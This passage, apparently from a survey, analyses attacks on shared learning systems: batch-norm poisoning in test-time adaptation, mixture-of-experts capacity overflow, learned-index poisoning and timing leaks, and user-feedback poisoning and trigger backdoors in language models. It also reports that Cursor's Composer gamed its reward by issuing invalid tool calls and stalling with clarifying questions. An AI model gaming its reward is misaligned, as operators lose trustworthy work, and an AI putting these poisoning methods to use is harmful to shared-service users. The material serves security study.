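Another defence is to replace the mean in each normalisation layer with the median, as Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) do in *MedBN*. They prove that malicious requests can't push the median outside the range of the honest values unless they make up at least half of the batch, whereas the mean has no such limit. In the ten-request example, the median is 0 whether the tenth value is 0 or 20, so the victim stays above it and keeps its class.

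MedBN still measures spread by averaging squared distances, though from the median rather than the mean, so an attacker can inflate it. In the example, changing the tenth request from 0 to 20 reduces the victim's normalised value from about 3.2 to about 0.16. The value stays positive, but a real classifier combines many features, and shrinking one can change the result. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which defended strongly but reduced accuracy too much.

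Their main tests used an attacker who knew the model, the defence, the whole batch and the correct labels. With recomputed means, and then with medians, the results for attacks on a single victim were:

| Dataset and attacker's share | Attack success with the mean | Attack success with MedBN | Error without an attack, mean → MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 20% | 83.91% | 19.16% | 14.92% → 15.19% |
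| CIFAR-100-C, 20% | 91.78% | 2.80% | 40.08% → 40.77% |
| ImageNet-C, 10% | 97.78% | 0.36% | 66.62% → 69.55% |

On ImageNet-C, MedBN lowers accuracy by almost three percentage points even when there is no attack. Its protection also weakens well before malicious pictures make up half of the batch. With 80 malicious pictures out of 200 on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded 38.27% of the time. MedBN was less effective against attacks meant to lower everyone's accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, such an attack raised the error rate to 31.02% with the mean and 22.34% with the median.

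A newer attack, from *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), does much better against MedBN. The paper assumes that the attacker has the original model but doesn't know the adaptation method or see other people's requests. The attacker wants the service to give a chosen label to any picture that contains a trigger, such as a patch stuck on an object that the victim will photograph. The attacker's own pictures, processed in the same batch as the victim's, make the trigger work. This resembles a backdoor, except that nobody tampers with the model before it enters service.

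With a faint wave pattern as the trigger, the attack succeeded against TENT 89.59% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and 96.79% on ImageNet-C. Without the attacker's pictures, the trigger produced the chosen label 2.85% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and never on ImageNet-C. Against MedBN, the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that a median gives an attacker's search little guidance, since a slight change to one value usually doesn't change the median. Their attacker avoids this by preparing its pictures on the original model, which uses means, and the same pictures then work against medians.

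This means that MedBN's low success rates don't carry over to every attack. It doesn't directly refute Park and colleagues' figures, because the victim's picture now has to contain a trigger, which probably makes the attacker's job easier. CoTTA's slow averaging held up better at first, limiting the new attack to a success rate of about 13%. That rate rose to about 41% when the attacker blurred, cropped and flipped its pictures during preparation.

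Operators can't detect any of this by tracking accuracy, because the service doesn't have the right answers to the requests. They can track how often the model predicts each label. Cruder attacks cause an obvious surge in one label, but Nguyen and Nguyen's attack left the overall mix of labels close to normal.

Other defences try to judge each picture's reliability before the model learns from it. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, make several blurred or otherwise altered copies of every picture, discard the version that agrees least with the rest, and adapt the model using a weighted average of the others' predictions. They report better resistance to attack on three image collections with several adaptation methods. They didn't test an attacker who follows the service's changes, only one who prepares pictures in advance on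 a substitute model. The model must also process every picture several times.

### When the damage outlasts the batch

If a service only recomputes μ and σ, the harm ends when the next batch arrives. Restoring an older checkpoint wouldn't help, because the same malicious picture would also disturb the restored model. The picture is therefore an adversarial input by the test given earlier, although an unusual one, because the wrong answer goes to someone other than the sender.

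TENT and similar methods carry their changes to γ and β into the next batch, so an attack on these parameters is poisoning and can affect people whose requests never shared a batch with the attacker's.

Park and colleagues compared attacks on a single batch with attacks on every batch. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT's error rate on honest pictures was 28.13% after a single-batch attack and 35.70% under continuous attack. Some of this increase must come from differences between the two tests other than accumulated damage, because the error rate also rose from 31.02% to 35.30% for the method that only recomputes μ and σ, which keeps nothing between batches.

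*R.I.P* (2024) describes a simple way to cause lasting damage without knowing the model, the adaptation method or other users' requests. The attacker sends pictures whose correct labels it knows, notes which pictures of one class the model gets wrong, and sends those again later, aiming to make the model collapse. The model learns from its own predictions, so each repeat can reinforce the mistake. The attack is especially hard to filter because the attacker doesn't need to alter the pictures.

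CoTTA resets a random 1% of the parameters to their original values at each step, instead of returning to an old checkpoint and losing everything learned since. In Su and colleagues' tests, random resetting helped when used alone but added nothing to the other defences. Some adaptation methods adapt to one picture at a time instead of a shared batch, so one customer's picture can't affect another's answer. Separate processing for each party would have the same effect. Wu and colleagues left the one-picture methods out of their tests because they usually perform worse.

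### Frozen models whose requests compete for capacity

Requests can interfere with each other even in a model that never learns in service. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. This makes a large model cheaper to run, since each token passes through only a small part of it. To keep the work evenly distributed, some implementations limit the number of tokens that an expert can accept from one batch. With B requests of T tokens each, n experts, and k experts per token, a common limit is

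capacity = C × kBT / n

where kBT/n is each expert's share if the load is perfectly even, and C sets how much unevenness the system tolerates. Once an expert is full, further tokens may go to another expert or skip the step.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed how an attacker could exploit the limit on how many tokens an expert can accept. Suppose two requests have two tokens each, and the model would send all four to the same expert, which can accept only two. If the system fills places in order, the first request's tokens fill the expert and leave no room for the second's. An attacker whose requests come first can therefore fill the experts that a victim's requests need.

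They demonstrated the attack on Mixtral-8×7B, an openly available language model with eight experts in each such layer. The victim's prompt asked for the sum of 1 and 1. The attacker wrote the other seven requests in the batch, and all eight were 12 tokens long. After 60 rounds of random changes to their tokens, the attacker's requests had filled one expert completely, and the model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1". Before the attack, the model had given "2" a probability of only 25.9% and "1" about 20%.

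The conditions favoured the attacker, which controlled seven-eighths of the batch, always placed the victim last, and could see the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens. Mixtral doesn't limit expert capacity by default, so Hayes and colleagues had to add a limit of 38 tokens out of 96 before the attack could work. The attack failed when they raised the limit to half of the tokens in the batch, put the victim first, or randomised the order of requests. They call the work a proof of concept in a toy setting and say it is unclear whether deployed models face a practical risk.

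The same competition can leak information. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) studies a design in which each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. Other users' text then affects whether an expert takes the attacker's tokens, so the answers the attacker receives can reveal something about that text.

In other work, the attacker supplies the model. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes hidden operations that copy data between requests in a batch. This is a supply-chain attack, which an ordinary customer couldn't carry out.

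There is little evidence about current services. According to *Capacity Overflow* (2026), mixture-of-experts models for images typically enforce a hard capacity limit, so the condition that Hayes and colleagues needed exists in current designs. Some language models, such as Mixtral, don't have it. These examples don't establish what large commercial services do, and a customer has no simple way to find out. The experiments on test-time adaptation used research benchmarks and assumed a shared service, and none of them attacked a live one. An operator can check its own system fairly easily by sending the same request to the same checkpoint in different batches and comparing the answers. Small numerical differences are normal, but if changing the other requests in the batch regularly changes the answer, the requests aren't isolated from each other.

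## What can one user do to a database that learns from everyone's queries?

A bank's database returns the same account balance no matter what other requests it is handling, but its response time and memory use may depend on other people. If a model inside the database has learned from every customer's data or queries, one customer could slow the service for the others, crash it, or find out something about them. Schuster and colleagues, who compare such models with processor caches, carried out one attack that crashes an index and two that leak information.

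### Why a wrong prediction usually costs only time

An index finds a record by its key, such as a customer number. Suppose a table holds one million records sorted by key. A binary search checks the middle key, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats, so it needs up to 20 comparisons. Most databases use a B-tree, which keeps sorted keys in blocks and follows pointers from one block to the next. A learned index instead uses a model to predict the record's position. If the prediction is never more than 10 positions off, the database needs to search only 21 positions, which takes at most five comparisons.

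Because that last search compares real keys, the database still finds the right record when a prediction is off by 10,000 positions, but the search takes longer. Models that help a database plan its work likewise affect only the running time, because every valid plan produces the same result.

Learned Bloom filters are a partial exception, because the harm from a misprediction depends on what the surrounding software does with it. A Bloom filter is a compact test of whether an item belongs to a set. It sometimes accepts an item that isn't in the set, but it never rejects one that is. If the database looks for the item afterwards, a false acceptance causes one wasted read. But if a mail program uses the filter as its list of trusted senders and checks nothing else, the same error lets spam through.

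The attacker can't see the predictions either. It can insert keys or send queries, but it observes only the returned records and the delay. Schuster and colleagues call this a level of indirection, and it makes attacks harder to design than those on an image classifier that returns its label. It also makes the risks easy to overlook. Thorsten Eisenhofer, one of their co-authors, complains that security research often examines models in isolation, even though they are parts of larger systems (Theobald, 2026, *Our New Faculty Dr. Thorsten Eisenhofer Introduces Himself*).

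Most of the evidence comes from research software. In *Making In-Memory Learned Indexes Efficient on Disk*, Zhang, Su and Zhang (2024) write that these indexes are said to perform lookups about ten times as fast as a traditional B-tree and reduce memory use by up to a thousandfold. Yet they knew of no major transaction-processing database that had chosen one. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness Issues of Updatable Learned Indexes*, consider robustness critical to real-world adoption. Schuster and colleagues first published their work as *Learned Systems Security* and called attacks on machine learning a universal threat to learned systems, but their 2025 version limits that claim to learned components in databases.

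### Distorting the predictions of a learned index

A key's position in a sorted table depends on how many other keys are smaller. Dividing that count by the total number of keys gives the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which a learned index essentially models. Adding one key shifts the correct position of every larger key. These positions are the model's training labels, so a false key can change the labels of honest keys, whereas a false item in ordinary poisoning leaves the honest items' labels unchanged.

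Take ten records with the keys 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. The line

position = key / 10

predicts every position perfectly. Now an attacker inserts the nine keys 11 to 19. The record with key 20 moves from position 2 to position 11, and the record with key 100 moves from 10 to 19. No straight line fits the new table well. The best one by the usual least-squares method is about

position = 3.8 + 0.17 × key

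and it is off by an average of two positions for the ten honest records. The attacker's keys are valid, and nothing about any one of them looks wrong.

Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020) were the first to study this kind of poisoning, in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*. They attacked single lines like the one above and then the recursive model index (RMI), a two-stage design in which a first model chooses which of many second-stage models will predict the position. They reported that poisoning increased the error of the whole index by up to 300 times and the error of individual second-stage models by up to 3,000 times.

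These figures measure the model's error, and lookup time grows much more slowly. Suppose poisoning increased the maximum error 300-fold, from 10 positions to 3,000, in the table of one million. The database would have to search 6,001 positions instead of 21, which takes 13 comparisons instead of five. A binary search of the whole table takes 20. An error of 30,000 positions would require 16. Each extra comparison can mean a slow fetch from memory or disk, so users might still notice the delay.

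Later papers examine how far the result extends. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies the single-line case theoretically. The evidence for complete indexes is less uniform. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) notes that Bachfischer and colleagues found that some poisoning strategies had only a slight effect on ALEX, an index that accepts new keys while in service. It adds that their tests used fairly small, synthetic datasets, which leaves open what happens in larger indexes that keep changing.

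The PGM-index covers the keys with straight segments and starts a new segment whenever the current one can't keep every prediction within a chosen distance ε of the key's true position. No inserted key can therefore push the error past ε. The attacker's remaining option is to make the keys so irregular that the index needs more segments. The number of segments is also limited, because each one (except perhaps the last) can cover at least 2ε keys. With one million keys and ε = 64, the index may need only one segment if the keys are evenly spaced and never needs more than about 7,800.

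*Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker injects keys before the operator builds the index. The paper reports that this degrades performance consistently more than earlier attacks that exploit how ALEX handles new keys. An attacker with an ordinary account could try this attack wherever the operator periodically rebuilds a shared index from everyone's records. It would be harder where the operator builds the index once from its own data.

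### Exhausting the memory of ALEX

ALEX is a tree whose leaves hold the keys and whose other nodes hold arrays of pointers to their children. Each slot in a pointer array covers an equal range of key values, so ALEX can compute which slot to follow with a linear function. This makes lookups fast, but ALEX must divide the key range evenly even when the keys are unevenly distributed.

Suppose a node has four slots covering keys from 0 to 1,000, so the third slot leads to a leaf for keys from 500 up to 750. An attacker inserts many keys between 500 and 500.001. The leaf becomes overfull or slow, and ALEX splits it in two. Only one of the node's slots led to the old leaf, so the node must double its array to eight slots to fit both halves. One new leaf covers 500 to 625 and the other covers 625 to 750. All the attacker's keys fall in the first leaf, which is as crowded as before, so the process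 repeats.

The array must double eighteen times before its slots are narrow enough to separate any of the attacker's keys. By then it has more than a million slots, most of which serve parts of the key range that never needed splitting. If the keys lie a thousand times closer together, it takes 28 doublings, and the array has over a billion slots, which take up 8.6 GB at eight bytes per pointer. Identical keys never separate. A B-tree avoids the problem because it splits a full block at its middle key, wherever that key lies, so each new block gets half of the keys.

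Schuster and colleagues carried out a poisoning attack that made an index's memory use grow exponentially and crashed it in seconds. A crash is more alarming than the 300-fold error above, which only makes lookups longer. If the index shares a machine with the rest of the database, everyone loses service when the machine runs out of memory. The attacker doesn't need to know other customers' queries or have a copy of their data, but does need permission to insert keys into the shared index and enough control over their values. An attacker can't choose customer numbers that the database assigns in sequence, but many tables are indexed on values that users supply, such as prices, coordinates or event times.

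An attacker can evade a block on users who insert unusually many records by inserting more slowly or using more accounts. The attack may also need few insertions. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* (2024) reports an out-of-memory error after only a few hundred malicious insertions. At one insertion a minute, 500 take a little over eight hours, and ten Sybil accounts could match that rate with one insertion every ten minutes each. A limit low enough to stop that would interfere with many legitimate customers.

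*Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* identifies several weaknesses in ALEX. A small attack exploits a safeguard that restructures the tree when part of it becomes extremely slow. In another, the attacker plans insertions so that the gaps ALEX keeps in its leaves for new keys waste as much memory as possible. A further attack slows lookups and insertions by adding keys that make the real key distribution differ more from the lines ALEX uses to predict positions.

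Splitting nodes and refitting lines should help ALEX recover from keys that merely distort a prediction, but an attacker can exploit the same operations to exhaust memory. A test that measures only prediction error or average lookup time could miss that attack. This probably explains how ALEX can look resistant in one study and fragile in another.

### Misleading the query planner

A database often has many ways, called plans, to answer one query. To list every order from customers in Lyon, it could find those customers and then their orders, or go through the orders and check each customer's address. The database's query optimiser picks the plan. All plans return the same list, but a bad one may take thousands of times as long as a good one.

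Bao is a learned query optimiser that works with a database's existing planner. For each query, Bao has the planner produce several plans by allowing or forbidding particular techniques. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take, and Bao usually runs the one predicted to be fastest. It records the actual time and periodically retrains on recent queries. If several customers share the database, all their queries enter the same training set.

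An attacker can use this to crowd out other users' queries. Suppose Bao trains on the latest 2,000 queries, and the attacker sends one quick query 1,900 times for every 100 queries from everyone else. Only one in 20 training examples then comes from other users. If the attacker fills the entire window, Bao has recent evidence about only that one query, which can erase the benefit of using Bao. Old reports in the bus app faded gradually, but here the 2,000th new query removes the last old one completely. Once the attacker stops, the model recovers at the same rate as honest queries refill the window.

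Discarding exact duplicates would stop the simplest version of the attack, but the attacker could change a date or name in each copy. The attack is far less serious than crashing ALEX, because the database can still answer every query and the operator can switch Bao off.

Wrong predictions about the size of results can slow queries much more. Most optimisers estimate how many rows each step of a plan will produce, and some research systems learn these estimates from past queries. Suppose a database has to join the output of one step to a table of 10,000 rows. It can compare every row of the output with every row of the table, or it can build a lookup structure first and read each row about once. If the estimator predicts a single output row, the first method looks best because it needs only 10,000 comparisons and no preparation. But if the output has 100,000 rows, that method makes a billion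 comparisons, whereas the second would have read about 110,000 rows.

A learned index searches near its prediction, so even large errors add only a few steps. A query optimiser chooses a plan based on its estimate, and the query's running time can grow in proportion to the error. An error of the same size is therefore much more dangerous in an optimiser than in an index.

*Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* cites attacks on learned size estimators and on learned index advisers, which recommend indexes for a database. If an adviser learns from a shared workload, an attacker could send many queries that filter on a column nobody else uses, until the adviser recommends an index for it. That index takes up space, and the database must update it whenever someone changes the table. If the operator limits the number of indexes, the new one may also displace an index that other customers need.

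An estimator can be vulnerable even if it uses no machine learning. HyperLogLog, a standard method for estimating how many distinct items a set contains, uses a fixed formula and a small summary of the data. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024) attacked it with 4,000 queries and consistently constructed inputs that made it overestimate or underestimate by 40%. The attacker learned enough by processing the answers to an ordinary-looking workload and did not need to choose queries based on earlier answers. Replacing a learned estimator with a traditional one therefore doesn't guarantee safety, though it does stop another user's past queries from changing the formula used for later estimates.

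### Detecting someone else's past queries

Query running times can also leak Bao's training data. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether another customer recently ran a particular query. If Bao's network trained on that query, it may have learned which plan suits the query and may choose a different plan than it otherwise would. The attacker runs the query, times it, and guesses from the running time whether the database has run it before.

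Schuster and colleagues confirmed by experiment that machine learning inside a database can leak past queries. The attacker guesses whether a given query was in the training set, and how much it gains depends on the precision and recall of those guesses. Precision is the share of "yes" guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of queries in the training set that get a "yes". Neither figure means much alone, since an attacker who guesses "yes" only in the clearest case can have perfect precision and still miss nearly every query in the training set.

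The attacker could use several timing signals, such as the average or the shortest of repeated runs, but it would have to know in advance which one works best, perhaps from tests on its own copy of the system. Picking the most accurate signal after the fact can make even random signals look informative. If five useless signals each have a 50% chance of being right, the best of them will be right in about 58% of 50 trials, on average.

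The reliability of an attack's positive guesses also depends on how many of the targeted queries were in the training set. Suppose an attack detects 60% of queries that were in the set and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that weren't. If half of the targeted queries were in the set, 92% of its positive guesses are correct. If only 1 in 100 was, 11% are correct. An attacker who already suspects that a competitor ran a certain query can therefore learn a lot from this attack, while one who tries thousands of unlikely queries will get mostly false alarms.

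Bao's design creates two practical obstacles for the attacker. First, the attacker's own test query enters the records, so after the next retraining the attacker may find the trace of that query instead of the victim's. The attacker has to finish measuring before then or wait until the window has dropped the test query. Second, the neural network works from a description of the plan, including estimated costs and sizes, so different queries with similar plans can leave similar traces. The attacker may learn the form of someone's query but not which name or account number it contained.

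In a training set of 100 queries, a single query is 1% of what the model learns from. In a set of 2,000, it would be 0.05%, and its effect on the choice of plan would probably be weaker. A customer who ran the query repeatedly would have a stronger effect.

### Inferring how another user's keys are distributed

The PGM-index leaks information in a different way, despite its limit on prediction error. Suppose an attacker and another user store keys in one index. The other user's keys fit on a few segments if they are evenly spaced, but need many more if they come in irregular clusters. Finding the right segment among 7,800 by binary search would take up to 13 extra comparisons. The PGM-index instead searches through further layers of lines built above the first, which also takes more work when there are more segments. The attacker can detect this extra work by looking up its own keys.

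Schuster and colleagues showed that one user of a learned index could find out how another user's keys were distributed by timing lookups of their own keys. The same attack on a B-tree should reveal much less. A B-tree built one key at a time can end up with fuller or emptier blocks depending on the order of insertion, but after a rebuild its shape depends on the number of keys and hardly at all on their values.

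The PGM-index guarantees a maximum time for every dataset, but that guarantee can't prevent this leak, because the times for two datasets can differ even when both are well below the maximum.

The attacker learns only which of two known distributions the keys follow. Recovering individual keys would be much harder. Still, knowing the distribution could be sensitive. If the keys are transaction times, a change from steady to clustered values may reveal that a business has started trading in bursts.

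An attacker can detect a small timing gap despite network delays by repeating the measurement. Suppose the two distributions differ by 0.1 microseconds per lookup and random delays typically vary by 10 microseconds. If the delays are independent and the attacker knows the two averages in advance, about 154,000 lookups are enough to tell the cases apart with 97.5% accuracy. A busy client could send that many without attracting much attention. A gap of 0.01 microseconds would require 100 times as many. If the server's load drifts during the measurement, the attacker needs more lookups or a better method.

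Timing leaks don't require learning either. Many companies keep several customers' records in one table and use row-level security, which filters each query so that a customer sees only its own rows. In *RLS Side Channels*, Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison (2023) found that the time a query takes can still reveal information about the hidden rows. The fair comparison for a learned database is therefore an ordinary one, because comparing it with a database that leaks nothing would exaggerate the risk that learning adds. Schuster and colleagues warn that the difference in exposure between learned and ordinary versions of a system is often subtle.

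### Comparing a model before and after an update

When a shared learner does return its predictions, an attacker can look for traces of other people's data by asking the same questions before and after an update. The bus app provides an extreme example. If its estimate moves from 2.00 to 2.05 after one report, anyone who knows the update rule can calculate the report exactly:

(2.05 − 0.99 × 2.00) / 0.01 = 7 minutes

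*Updates-Leak* (2019) showed that changes in a model's outputs can reveal new training data even when no such formula is available. The attacker sends a fixed set of probe items to both versions of the model. One neural network condenses the differences between the answers, and another turns the result into a guess about what the operator added. If the update contains one item, the attack can infer its label or approximately reconstruct it. For larger updates, the attack estimates the mix of labels or tries to reconstruct each item. A model that leaks little about its whole training set may leak more about its latest batch, because comparing the two versions removes most of what they have in common.

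This comparison is easiest when the operator updates after every item, because each change in the answers then comes from one contribution. If 100 reports arrive between two readings of the bus estimate, an observer can calculate only a weighted sum of them. Batching helps less when the attacker controls most of the accounts. An attacker who supplied 99 of the 100 reports and knows where the other one fell in the sequence can subtract their own and recover the other report exactly.

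## Can ordinary users change a language model for everyone?

When a language model learns from its users, its wrong predictions can do more harm than wasting time. How easily an ordinary user can cause wrong predictions for everyone depends on how the operator trains the model on people's reactions to its answers.

Cursor's coding assistant, Composer, which edits files and runs commands for programmers, learns this way in a live product. According to Jackson and colleagues, each round of updates starts with Cursor collecting billions of tokens from people using the current checkpoint. Cursor converts their reactions into rewards, which are numbers that rate what the model did, and uses reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The new checkpoint must pass a set of checks, including Cursor's own benchmark, before it serves anyone. Each round takes five hours, and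 the short cycle matters because this kind of training works best on reactions to the checkpoint being updated.

Cursor checked the results with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users. With the improved version, the assistant's edits stayed in the programmers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

The model also learned bad habits from the loop. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Because discarded examples never received a negative reward, the model learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts those calls as failures. The reward also depended partly on the edits the model made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.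 Its editing rate fell until Cursor noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

Both habits are examples of reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving the work. Neither habit came from a user attacking the model, and the A/B results aren't evidence of an attack either. The clarifying questions were easy to catch because they changed an overall rate. If an attacker made the assistant write insecure code for one little-used library, the same graph would barely change.

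Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, learns from a simpler signal, so it is easier to work out what a dishonest user could do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion that users accept with probability p then has an average reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

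so the model learns to show suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Suppose honest programmers accept a certain insecure suggestion 20% of the time, and its average reward is −0.05, so training discourages it. If an attacker receives a share s of these suggestions and always accepts them, the acceptance rate rises to 0.2 + 0.8s, and the average reward turns positive once s exceeds 1/16. The attacker needs more than 62,500 acceptances if the suggestion appears a million times a day, but only 11 if it appears 160 times. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and the effect of 11 examples might be too small to distinguish from noise in a large batch. But the calculation suggests that an attacker should target parts of a shared model that few honest people use.

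### Voting for a false answer

To make a chat assistant claim that an imaginary animal exists, an attacker must first get the model to write the claim. In the attack Hillel and colleagues describe, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when the false one appears. In a stronger version, the prompt also includes the question the attacker wants the model to get wrong, which ties the false statement to that question.

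Models often comply with the request. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, produced the false statement 46.67% and 68% of the time, respectively. GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, produced it 43% of the time, but Hillel and colleagues tested only whether it would follow such a prompt and did not train it.

The random choice matters because training changes an uncertain answer most easily. Treat the two statements as the only possible answers, and let p be the probability of the false one. The model computes p from the gap s between the scores it gives the two statements:

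p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A thumbs-up on the false statement pushes s up in proportion to 1 − p, and a thumbs-down on the true statement pushes it up in proportion to p. The attacker sees the false statement with probability p and the true one with probability 1 − p, so the average push per request is proportional to

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. At p = 0.01 or p = 0.99 it is about 0.02, or 25 times smaller. The attacker rarely gets a chance to reward the false answer if the model almost never gives it, and a reward can change little if the model almost always does.

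Most of the experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For a prompt x, an answer y and a vote f of +1 or −1, it reduces the loss

1 − σ(fβ(r − z₀)), where r = log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strictly the method keeps the model close to the reference, and z₀ measures how far the model has moved from the reference overall. Hillel and colleagues say the attack works by choosing prompts for which r starts near zero. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reference is normally a copy of the starting model, so r starts at zero for every prompt. The p(1 − p) term better explains the advantage of a random choice.

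### What the votes changed

Hillel and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples with ordinary ones from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. They then tested the trained model without the random-choice prompt. In some tests, they gave the model a true statement and a false one. In others, they asked an open question, and GPT-4o judged whether the reply repeated the false claim. For insecure code, they looked for programs that connect to a website without checking its security certificate, which lets someone on the network intercept the data.

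| What the attacker wanted | Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Poisoned choice, two options | Poisoned reply, open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary animals | 200 | 1,800 | 51% | No clear effect |
| Imaginary animals, target question added | 200 | 1,800 | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 200 | 1,800 | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 100 | 10,000 | 73% | – |
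| Insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time for imaginary animals and 34% of the time for financial news. The rate was higher for financial news because a small model's predictions about market events are often uncertain.

The result with 100 poisoned examples is the most troubling for a shared service because the attack takes little effort. At Qwen's rate, an attacker would have to send about 214 requests to get the false statement 100 times. On the hypothetical service described earlier, which accepts 50 ratings a day from each account, one person with one account could do that in under five days.

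The attack also left general ability almost unchanged, as measured by TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects. A release check that used only such scores would probably let the poisoned checkpoint through.

The table also shows that the success was narrow. A model with no preference between two options will pick the false one half the time, so the rise from 5% to 51% shows that the votes removed a strong preference for the truth, but not that they created a preference for the falsehood. The rates of 65% and 73% are stronger evidence of such a preference, though users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements.

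On open questions, the model's replies mostly reflected what it had learned earlier. This happened with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, whether 10%, 30% or 40% of them were poisoned, so even 2,000 poisoned examples weren't enough. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false claims appeared in only 16% of replies. It would be highly unusual for an attacker to supply half of all feedback.

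Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the insecure version, so the attack only had to make it more common. To add a new fact, an attack has to override what the model already generates about the subject. If that explanation is right, an attacker would have more success reinforcing a bad behavior the model already has than introducing an invented claim.

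The voting interface also seems to weaken the attack on facts. When Hillel and colleagues skipped the random-choice prompt and put false answers to the target questions directly into the training data, the model repeated those answers in 93% of open-ended tests. KTO can therefore teach a model a false fact, but an ordinary user has trouble getting the right examples into the training data.

The attack was much weaker under DPO, another common training method, which learns from a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. With 200 poisoned pairs out of 2,000, Hillel and colleagues report poisoned choices in 11% of two-option tests and poisoned replies to 5% of open questions. They call these effects "comparable" to those under KTO, which is hard to accept when the matching two-option figures for KTO are 51% and 65%. They don't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase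 over the original model, but the effect is far smaller either way. These results suggest that DPO isn't immune and that an operator's choice of training method may matter a great deal.

None of these tests involved a live service. A script built the training sets and assigned the votes, and the reported results come from one seven-billion-parameter model, with cross-checks on another of the same size. Commercial operators may filter feedback, limit how much each account contributes or combine votes with other signals. The experiments also don't include the later rounds of honest feedback that would follow in a real update loop. Honest votes can cause problems too, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but that episode isn't evidence that a hostile user could choose how a model changes.

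### Does honest data dilute the poison?

In the bus app, a fixed number of false reports matters less as honest reports accumulate. But if the app keeps a separate estimate for each route, twenty false reports about a route nobody else uses will distort its estimate, and a million honest reports about other routes won't correct it. A language model doesn't separate subjects so neatly, but Hillel and colleagues suspect that something similar explains their results. The poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while most honest feedback concerns other matters and doesn't counteract them.

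The best evidence on dilution comes from an earlier stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn a backdoor that made it produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

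The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The backdoor was about equally effective across sizes, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. An attack that needs 250 documents, rather than a fixed percentage of the training text, doesn't get harder as models get larger.

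Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public interface.

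The figure of 250 can't be assumed to hold for users who vote on answers. In these experiments, the attacker writes complete training examples and can include any trigger. Clean documents almost never contain that trigger, so they can't contradict what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones. In the fine-tuning tests, most of the extra clean data concerned harmless requests. There were always as many clean examples showing refusals as poisoned examples, so the tests don't show what happens when clean data on the same subject greatly outnumber the poison.

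The models were also smaller than leading commercial ones, and the behaviours were simple. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had entered the data. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training that a commercial model receives afterwards.

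Other work found that the share of poisoned data matters. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier attack on training from human feedback that needed at least 5% of the data, which its authors thought might be impractical. If a service trains on a million ratings, 5% is 50,000, or 200 times the 250 documents above. The two attacks differ in their training stage and goal, so neither number can be applied to the other attack.

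The share of poisoned data also matters when honest data directly contradict it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training models of up to seven billion parameters on true and false versions of the same 52 facts. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27–33% when half were, and more than 55% when at least 90% were. The paper's summary states that 50–100% poisoning changed more than half of the answers, but the detailed results support this only at the upper end of that range.

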